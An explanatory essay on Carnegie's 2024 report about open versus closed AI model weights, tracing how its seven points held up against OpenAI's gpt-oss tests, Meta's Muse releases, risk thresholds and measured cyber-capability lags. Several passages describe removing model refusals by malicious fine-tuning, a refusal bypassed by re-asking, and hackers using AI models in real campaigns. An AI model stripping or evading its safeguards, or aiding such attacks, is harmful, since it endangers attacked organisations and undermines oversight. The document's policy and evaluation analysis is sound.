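# Carnegie's 2024 Report "Beyond Open vs. Closed" and How Its Conclusions Have Held Up

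## What did the report say, and who agreed to it?

On 23 July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a paper by Jon Bateman, Dan Baer and colleagues. It concerns whether developers of powerful AI models should let the public download their models or keep them in-house. The eighteen authors came from AI companies, universities and civil society organisations. They listed seven points on which they saw agreement emerging between camps that had disagreed, and seventeen questions that remained open.

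### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

The paper is about foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and that people can use for many tasks. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps the training data and everything else private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people use the model through a service run by the developer or a partner.

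Developers cannot take back model weights once they have published them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can ask download sites to remove the files, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. The developer also cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, or stop them from removing its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its behaviour. (Kapoor and colleagues add that closed models have a similar weakness when their developers offer fine-tuning as a service.) A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody has to install it, and that people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to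 keep the old version.

Holding weights back has not always worked either. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, planning to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked after twelve days. In March 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. Those weights also leaked, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's release strategy.

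### The dispute before the meeting

Developers had argued about release since at least 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it looked for misuse, of which it found no evidence. This was an early staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. Solaiman found that large companies then moved towards closed release. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) records that by 2023 AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection and OpenAI kept the weights of their flagship models private. OpenAI had published the weights of its speech model Whisper, and Meta released those of Llama 2 in July 2023. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) presented OpenAI and Zuckerberg as representing the two sides.

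The case for openness rested on concerns about power, safety and scientific research. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail to make anyone safer and would concentrate control of the technology in a few hands. In October 2023, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* acknowledged that bad actors can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. More than 1,800 people signed it, according to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*. Scientists also need weights to study how a model works inside, and they cannot repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer has retired it.

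Seger and colleagues argued for restricting some future models. They wrote that openness had brought large net benefits up to then and that existing models arguably fell short of the most extreme dangers, but that a later model might help people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. With ordinary software, open code tends to help defenders more than attackers, since many people look for bugs and the fixes are usually simple. Seger and colleagues expected the opposite for highly capable models, because attackers can strip out the safeguards, while researchers need much time and money to find a model's flaws and often have no straightforward fix. They also thought that developers could obtain many of the benefits of openness by safer means, such as structured access, which gives outsiders limited access for particular purposes without handing over the weights. They concluded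 that some highly capable models would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially".

Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models for download, described six degrees of release rather than a simple choice between open and closed. From least to most open, they are: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights, and a fully open system with its training data and documentation. Each step towards openness makes outside research easier but misuse harder to control.

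Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to argue about particular cases. They asked how much risk a release adds to what people could already do without it, and called this addition the marginal risk. Measuring it requires a baseline, such as a search engine, older software or a closed model. If a model only repeats biological facts that are on Wikipedia, its marginal risk is small. Their procedure has six steps:

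1. Name the threat and the attacker.
2. Describe the risk that exists already.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open weights add.
5. Judge how hard the addition would be to defend against.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then analyzed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, given the models of early 2024. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and the model may then run on a phone or laptop. They also acknowledged that the method offers no way to weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

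The idea of marginal risk was thus circulating well before Carnegie's meeting. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) had called it the critical question, and participants in a February 2024 gathering at Columbia University recommended it too, as Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* reports. In October 2023 President Biden had also set a deadline for a government report on models with widely available weights, and in February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public for comments on more than fifty questions. Bateman and colleagues credit this call to another Commerce agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but their own footnote shows that it was NTIA's, as does the reply that the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) addressed to NTIA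 that March.

### Bellagio and the eighteen signers

Carnegie brought its group together in late April 2024 at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. The participants talked for several days and then co-signed the paper.

Four of them worked for companies that build or distribute models: Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, Nicklas Berild Lundblad of Google DeepMind, Polina Zvyagina of Meta and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. Aviya Skowron came from EleutherAI, a research collective that publishes its models in full. The academics were Peter Henderson (Princeton), Larry Lessig (Harvard Law School), Helen Toner (Georgetown), Deborah Raji (Berkeley and the Mozilla Foundation) and Janet Napolitano (Berkeley), a former US secretary of homeland security. Stephanie Bell worked at the Partnership on AI, Brodi Kotila at RAND and Elizabeth Seger at the British think tank Demos. Glenn Brown,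 a consultant, sat on the board of Creative Commons. The remaining four were from Carnegie: Bateman, Baer, the China specialist Matt Sheehan and the president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

This is a broad group, and Meta and Anthropic had made opposite choices about their main models. But several members had already written about the question, some of them together. Solaiman and Seger had each led one of the papers described above, Henderson and Skowron were co-authors of Kapoor's, and Seger and colleagues had thanked Solaiman for comments on theirs. The agreement at Bellagio is therefore weaker evidence about the two camps as a whole than agreement among their fiercest members would have been. Nobody from OpenAI or a Chinese developer signed, although Carnegie thanks Jason Kwon of OpenAI for his input.

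### The seven points

The signers begin by saying that open and closed models both have legitimate roles and will inevitably exist side by side (point 1). Their reason is that, for the vast majority of models released so far, broad access had caused no known harm greater than its apparent benefits. They make an exception for a "select subset" of models, mostly future ones, whose abilities might exceed the available safeguards. In the explanation under the point, they allow that this subset may already include a few existing models, but they name none. For such models they recommend "precautionary friction", their term for staged release, structured access and similar delays before a developer publishes weights. They wanted the debate to move from whether models should be open to where to draw the line in specific cases. They do not say where that line is, or what a developer should do if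 the early stages of a staged release go badly.

Point 2 treats openness as a spectrum that covers several goals, including transparency, competition and wider access. These goals can conflict. Published weights let independent researchers find flaws, but they also let criminals remove safeguards. Publishing weights also does not guarantee the expected benefits. The signers imagine an open-weight model with a generous licence but poor documentation and little ability outside English, and compare it with a closed model from a transparent non-profit that gives free support to users in poor countries. Solaiman and others later developed this point in *Beyond Release* (2025), which examines whether people have the resources and skills to use what a developer has made available.

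The signers nonetheless think weights deserve special attention, because publishing them tends to increase both the good and the harm a model can do (point 3). Once the weights are public, anyone with the skill can adapt the model indefinitely, and the developer can't monitor or stop them. The signers call this a tendency "in principle" and give counterexamples. A closed model is no safer if its developer fails to monitor use or enforce its terms, and an open model that costs too much to run does not widen access.

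The signers agreed that developers should base release decisions on marginal risks and marginal benefits, and that more capable models need more thorough testing before release and monitoring afterwards (point 4). By including benefits, they partly filled the gap that Kapoor and colleagues had admitted. But they did not specify a baseline. A new model may add a good deal compared with a search engine but almost nothing compared with an open model released three months earlier. With the second baseline, a long series of releases could raise the overall risk even though each one passes the test.

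In point 5, the signers said they saw no compelling evidence that any major AI company had released an open model "which, in retrospect, it clearly shouldn't have". They called this judgement "tentative at best", because nobody yet knew how to measure a model's overall impact and monitoring after release was at an early stage. They excluded small models, some of which people design to do harm, and described these as a known but neglected problem. The finding did not reassure them about the future, and they wanted many of the most advanced models to go through precautionary friction before any release of weights.

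The signers say that because the evidence is poor, every release decision reflects how much risk and uncertainty the people deciding will tolerate (point 6). That is a value judgement, and a small number of mostly Western companies had been making it in private. The signers ask that decisions at least be consistent, take account of more than profit, and come with a public explanation. They leave for later debate who should decide and with what powers of enforcement.

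In point 7, the signers warn against treating open models as a kind of open-source software. The strict definition of open-source software requires a licence that allows almost any use, modification and redistribution, which many open-weight models lack. A programmer can also read open-source code and work out what the program does, but nobody can yet do this with a model's weights. The signers acknowledge many ties between open models and open-source software, including the open-source tools that developers use to build both open and closed models, and note that others were still working on a definition of open-source AI. That definition is still disputed. Stanford HAI, for instance, asks for training data and code as well as weights.

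### The seventeen questions

The signers sorted what they could not agree on, or did not know, into five groups.

| Group | What the questions ask |
|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | 1. How much does weight release matter? 2. Should there be a common list of benefits and harms? 3. How can accidents and slow, diffuse effects get more attention? 4. How can governance cope with rapid change in the industry? |
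| Better data | 5. Which evaluations do we need? 6. What will better evaluations achieve? 7. How good are monitoring and enforcement after release? 8. What is government's role in evaluation? |
| Tripwires and risk tolerance | 9. Do companies' risk thresholds work? 10. What form should thresholds take? 11. What other safeguards are there? |
| Domestic governance | 12. How should industry and government share responsibility? 13. Which parts of the patchwork of rules need work? 14. How can both expertise and public participation grow? |
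| International governance | 15. What should countries govern jointly? 16. How can they overcome rivalry and deadlock? 17. How should richer countries engage with the Global South? |

Later events provided evidence on six of these questions. Question 1 returns to point 3, because the signers could not tell how often closed models were as safe in practice as in theory. They added that each new release may come to matter less if capable open models keep multiplying, though they called this only one possible scenario. Question 7 concerns the main advantage claimed for closed models, that their developers can watch for abuse and stop it. Companies had published very little about this.

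Questions 9 and 10 are about risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish theirs. The signers welcomed this, but found the existing documents abstract and vague about who inside a company would enforce the thresholds. They were also unsure whether a threshold should be a number, like the amount of computing power in Biden's order, a description in words, or a mixture of both. In question 11 they look for further protections, from safeguards that resist fine-tuning and "kill switches" in chips to better defences against disease and hacking across society. Question 16 is about rivalry between states, especially the United States and China, whose recent direct talks on AI gave the signers some hope.

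### What kind of agreement this was

The signers speak only for themselves and state that the seven points are not commitments by them or their organisations. Zvyagina's signature did not bind Meta, nor did Ganguli's bind Anthropic. None of the points sets a threshold, lists dangerous capabilities or includes a test that a developer could fail.

This vagueness let people sign who wanted quite different things. On 29 July 2024, six days after publication, Lessig argued in The Economist that not all AI models should be freely available. He wrote of the danger of misuse, "At some point, that risk is clearly too great" (Berkman Klein Center, *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar*, 2024). In a Transformer interview, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he more bluntly compared open weights to a bomb that developers give away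 with no means of defusing it. These views are consistent with point 1, since Lessig thought current models unlikely to pose a significant risk and said that open projects were the only way AI would reach the developing world. But Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was saying in the same period that the future "has to be open source". A Meta employee and Lessig could both endorse restricting a "select subset" of models because the paper does not specify how large the subset is.

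They also did not settle whether a developer must show that a release is safe or its critics must show that it is dangerous. Nobody appears to have published a sustained critique of the paper, but later writers who share its starting point disagree on this question. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), from the think tank New America, describes openness as a spectrum and argues for more of it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed, but proposes that developers demonstrate safety before each further step toward openness.

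Some of the seven points could hardly turn out false. Points 2 and 7 draw distinctions, which people may find useful or ignore. Points 4 and 6 are advice. Readers can check whether developers followed it, but if developers ignored it, that wouldn't show the advice was wrong. Point 3 has so many qualifications that almost any outcome would fit it.

Events could more easily prove point 1 wrong, because it both describes the debate and makes a forecast. Ideological camps could form again, and open models could disappear from the frontier if developers lost interest in publishing them or governments forbade it. Point 5 is the easiest to overturn, since a single bad release would be enough. But the release must come from a major company, the evidence must be compelling and the mistake must be clear, and the signers do not say what evidence would count. Henderson and Skowron had already put their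 names to the finding that open image models add considerably to the production of fake sexual images. They could also sign point 5 without contradiction, because someone can believe that a model does serious harm but even more good.

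## Have developers decided model by model, as the report advised?

Several large developers now publish the weights of some models and withhold those of others. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed, but in August 2025 it released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Meta, long the best-known corporate defender of open release, launched a closed flagship in April 2026 and a small open model four months later. Google keeps its Gemini models closed and publishes Gemma, a family it builds from Gemini research. Bateman and colleagues had already noticed this mix in 2024, and point 1 still describes these companies accurately.

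But a company can mix open and closed models for purely commercial reasons, by selling its best model and giving away a weaker one. Under points 4 and 6, developers should compare the risks and benefits of each release with what already exists, and explain the decision publicly. OpenAI documented its gpt-oss decision in detail, so it is a good case to check against that advice.

### How OpenAI estimated the worst case

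Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the tests that OpenAI ran before the release. They write that developers of recent open models, including Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. They object that this measures the model as published, while an attacker can retrain it. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. They then tested these copies but did not release them.

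The imagined attacker had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its best training methods, so few real attackers would do better.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the tests. Could an attacker push the model to the company's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking? And would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology? In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 served as a yardstick. (It was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.)

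The retrained biology version scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work, but below o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI also compared it with three open models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the strongest of the four, but its lead was mostly small and was clear only on a new test built from experts' unpublished laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found in further tests that the retrained version was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of R1-0528.

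In hacking, the retrained version scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to attackers, without significantly advancing the frontier.

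They also caution that their training data was small, their tools were simple, and most of the tests measure harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. A better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. As a safeguard before release, OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model's biology scores stayed in line with its general ability.

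OpenAI came close to meeting point 6 on public reasons. It showed an early draft to SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. These reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent, and published its reasons for rejecting the other three highly urgent ones. But the reviewers advised on the method, and OpenAI alone decided whether the results were good enough.

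OpenAI did much less to assess benefits. In the model card, it suggests that open models could help global health, where privacy and cost matter, and shows gpt-oss-120b nearly matching its own closed model o3 on a health benchmark. If Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 had already brought open models to about the same level in biology, the extra benefit of another one may have been small too. Point 4 involves judging both risks and benefits, but OpenAI compared only the risks with those of competing open models.

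### One model, several estimates of added risk

The report did not settle what developers should compare a new model with, and the gpt-oss figures show how much that choice matters. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on the tacit-knowledge test, and that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed comparably. Wallace and colleagues report that their retrained version scored one point above o3. The two figures are probably for different versions of the model. Some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error several points wide, so neither figure is good evidence of a real difference from o3.

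| Baseline | Result for gpt-oss-120b | Added risk it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A strong individual expert (63% on the tacit-knowledge test) | Higher | Possibly large |
| Closed o3, on the same test | About a point lower or higher | Close to none, if o3's safeguards fail |
| Open DeepSeek R1-0528, on SecureBio's tests | 3 to 5 points higher after retraining | Small |
| Open Kimi K2, on the tacit-knowledge test | About the same | Close to none |

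The comparison with o3 depends on how easily people can get around a closed model's safeguards. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent what someone might get by tricking the public version or splitting a dangerous request into innocent parts. If people can easily do that, gpt-oss adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do. But if OpenAI's refusals and monitoring work well, attackers couldn't previously get that help from o3, and publishing a model of similar ability adds a good deal. The test scores don't show which is the case, and the signers had said in 2024 that they could not tell how well closed safeguards work in practice.

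The baseline also changed while OpenAI was working. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found that these models were so advanced that gpt-oss was no longer a significant step forward. The estimated risk of releasing gpt-oss fell because two other companies had published their models' weights first.

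OpenAI may even have overstated its model's lead. It did not retrain the other open models in the same way or give them the same tools, so an attacker could probably get more from them than their scores suggest. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues ran no trial in which novices attempted a task with and without the model. The table therefore lacks the baseline closest to the signers' example, a novice with a search engine.

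### Small steps that add up

A baseline that rises with every release lets small increases add up. If a rule allows each developer to publish a model up to three points better than the best open one, ten releases could raise the best open model by thirty points without anyone breaking the rule. The signers worried about similar gradual change, which they called the "boiling frog", but they meant AI's influence across society rather than a sequence of releases. Wallace and colleagues warn that their own method has this weakness, because a series of open releases could push capabilities to High or beyond without any single clear jump.

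Their answer is to assess absolute risk as well. OpenAI's first question tested absolute risk, since a model that reached High after retraining would have failed regardless of how many similar models were already available. This works only if the limit stays fixed. OpenAI defines High by the extra help a model gives novices, and that help will look smaller if novices are assumed to already have last year's open models. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* addresses this more directly by covering only catastrophes that people cannot cause using existing tools without general-purpose AI, so earlier AI releases do not shift the baseline.

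Another reply is that one company's restraint achieves little, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one, such as Kimi K2, is already public. This is a fair argument for a single decision, but every developer can make it, and the least cautious company then sets the baseline for the rest. The argument also doesn't apply to the first model to reach a new level of capability.

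Gradual progress may give society time to prepare, and Wallace and colleagues call for investment in defences against biological and computer attacks. They warn that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. The extra time helps only if people use it to build those defences, and OpenAI's tests of the model do not measure whether they have. An absolute limit therefore seems the best protection against accumulating risk, with marginal risk as a second test for models below that limit.

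### Meta's changes of course

In July 2024, the month the Carnegie paper appeared, Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, including those of its largest model. Llama 4 followed in April 2025. Meta then published no new open-weight model in its main line for sixteen months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because outside developers could access it only through a private preview for selected partners. The company said it hoped to open-source future versions.

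According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high risk". After adding safeguards, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and launched the model in its own Meta AI product. The first rating would support a judgement that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release in its current form. Some coverage has said that Meta made this judgement, but it does not appear in the report's abstract, risk summary or account of how the company approved the launch.

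Those safeguards included refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Meta can monitor users only while it runs the model itself, and anyone with the weights could train the refusals away. Meta did not test what malicious retraining could achieve, reasoning that users would not have the weights. The lower rating therefore applies to the closed product and does not measure how safe a downloadable version would be. To defend an open release, Meta would have needed something like OpenAI's test.

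Meta's report also illustrates the baseline problem. The company compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on practical obstacles an attacker would face. The strongest open model scored 56 on biological threats, against Muse Spark's 50, and both scored 92 on carrying out an attack. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 67 to 53. By the marginal standard, publishing Muse Spark would have added little risk in biology, since an open model already did as well, but Muse Spark was still high risk by Meta's own threshold.

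In July, Meta (2026) reported that its successor model, Muse Spark 1.1, also reached "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of human control. On 10 August, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters (individual weights), which Meta made by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use. Glimmer scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, while the closed Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57. Open models of similar ability already existed, including Kimi K2.5, which scored 36. Glimmer's model card, on NVIDIA's site, lists catastrophic risk among the subjects of the model's safety tests.

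Opening the weaker model and keeping the stronger one closed looks like the model-by-model practice that the signers wanted. But on the same day Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 as well, "in the next few weeks" according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Mark Zuckerberg argued in a long essay published with the announcement that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that America needs open models to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot. He also asked for Washington's support.

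These are political and commercial arguments, and they would apply equally to a safe model and a dangerous one. They had also applied in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. Under Point 6, companies should apply their reasons consistently and explain them. Meta had promised to do this in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which said that the company would publish the rationale for its deployment decisions and apply the same standards to open and closed releases. Its reports explain why it thought the closed products were safe enough, but not why it chose closed over open, which readers have to guess from the company's changing strategy.

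### Google and the Chinese developers

Google has kept Gemini closed and published Gemma more consistently than Meta has followed any policy. Keeping Gemini closed reduces the risk from Google's most capable system and protects the product it sells. Safety and profit both favor this policy, so it isn't enough to show which matters more to Google. Stronger evidence would be Google withholding a Gemma model it had planned to publish, or opening a model that competed with Gemini.

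DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have openly released models much closer to the top of their range. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, scored above OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks, and that Kimi K2.5 had the best results of any model in some kinds of web research when it appeared a month later. These companies therefore faced the harder decision of whether to release such capable models openly, which Google avoids by publishing Gemma instead of Gemini.

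There is little record of how they answered it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies that have published such policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but none of the three Chinese developers. They may still have run tests, but *Beyond the Binary* found wide differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. Some of the public evidence about biological risk from Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1-0528 comes from OpenAI, a competitor that tested them after their release to compare them with gpt-oss.

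Z.ai has since gone further by working with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, on a framework for companies that publish weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that publication is irreversible, which worried the Carnegie signers, and ask which ordinary safety procedures stop working once the developer no longer controls the model. They conclude that a developer planning to publish weights should act on warning signs at a lower level of capability, because it cannot rely on monitoring or restricted access to reduce the risk. They would base the safety margin on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. The framework is guidance, and its effect will depend on whether Z.ai delays or withholds a model because of it.

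### Do the thresholds decide anything?

In 2024 the signers asked whether risk thresholds should be numbers or descriptions (question 10). Companies have mostly combined the two, using a description as the threshold and test scores as evidence. OpenAI, for example, describes its High threshold in words and uses experts' scores as indicators, such as 36.4% on its test of unpublished laboratory procedures. This leaves room for judgement, but a fixed number would also be a problem because a developer can change the test, the tools or the version of the model.

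Meta has also reworded its framework. It used to assess whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. It now assesses whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, and keeps the older phrase only for part of the highest category, "critical". More models will meet the new test, since a model can contribute to an attack that people could also carry out by other means. But Meta has softened its commitment on critical models. It used to say it would stop developing one if it could not reduce the risk, and now says it will continue only if safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Meta also names the officials who decide, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, which addresses one of the signers' complaints about the first frameworks.

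None of these companies appears to have a separate threshold for publishing weights, and Tse and colleagues write that thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated". OpenAI came closest with gpt-oss, when it applied its ordinary threshold to a version it had retrained for harmful uses. Meta's framework implies a limit but doesn't state one. If a model is high risk before safeguards, the framework requires Meta to protect the weights against theft and tampering, which would serve little purpose if Meta then published them. If Muse Spark 1.2 gets the same rating as its two predecessors, Meta's promise to publish it is hard to reconcile with that requirement, unless the company can show that the model's safeguards survive retraining. Meta says it would update its risk report when a model moves from closed to open release, and it should use that update to explain how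 publication is consistent with the requirement.

On question 9, thresholds have changed how companies deploy models. Meta added safeguards to Muse Spark because of its high rating. Zhang cites Anthropic, which kept its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities, though Anthropic keeps the weights of its main models private anyway. The evidence that thresholds have changed decisions about releasing weights is much weaker. Gpt-oss passed its tests, so the threshold didn't block its release, and Meta has not said that it kept Muse Spark closed because of the rating.

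Thresholds may constrain developers more often as models improve. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help an attacker. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning in February 2026 that ruling out the next level "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods. A closed developer can respond to that uncertainty by adding monitoring and restricting access. A developer that wants to publish weights has to find safeguards that remain after someone tries to remove them, accept the risk, or keep the model closed.

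## Is there now an open release that clearly should not have happened?

Public evidence does not yet show that any open release of a language model clearly should not have happened. Hackers have used open models, but no documented case shows that they needed the weights to be public. Open image models are stronger candidates, because people have modified them to make sexual images of children.

A fair test of point 5 would require three things. The harm must be documented, since a worrying test score only shows what a model could do. The open weights must have helped cause it, for example because the attacker retrained the model or ran it where the developer could not see. And the attacker must have been unlikely to do as well with a closed model or another tool available at the time.

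### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software vulnerability. AISI then counted the months between each model's release and that of closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

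AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

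Two other organisations have made comparable estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Ability compared | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
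| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures do not show a steady narrowing. Epoch AI estimated the general gap at about three months in October 2025, slightly less than in May 2026. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers can train their models on public questions or very similar material.

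A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what the models can do. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had put online on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights by the 27th. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 vulnerabilities in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best closed models gained full control of the target for about 20 of them, while Kimi K3 never did. The simulated network had no defenders, so the one complete attack shows only that Kimi K3 can break into small, poorly protected systems once someone has given it a way in.

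The short time between releases partly supports the argument that one release adds little. Attackers who could get past the safeguards on Opus 4.6 had access to GLM-5.2's level of ability four months before Z.ai published it. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed, attackers would have had to wait only a few more weeks for Moonshot's stronger model, provided Moonshot kept to its plan. The argument is weaker for Kimi K3, which went well beyond the best open model of the previous month.

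Open models can offer lower costs as well as added ability. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, on tasks that both models solved reliably. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards barely affected the tests. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got around this by asking again.

The lag also determines how long defenders have to prepare. According to AISI, people with access to the best closed models can use that time to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI does not claim to know whether open models will catch up with those as quickly.

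They have continued to improve. In October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. The same month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Both findings come from researchers studying what the model can do, and neither involved an attack on a real victim.

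### Hacking with open and closed models

The best-documented large hacking campaign to use AI relied on a closed model. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations in 2025 and broke into several. Anthropic itself discovered the campaign.

Evidence about open models comes largely from firms that investigate attacks. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg story from August 2026, reports the Taiwanese firm TeamT5's finding that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to write malicious software. TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers used DeepSeek to write attack code and map a company's internet domains. The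 story gives no totals, so readers cannot tell how large the increase was or how much of it AI caused. TeamT5 also could not always identify which model the hackers had used.

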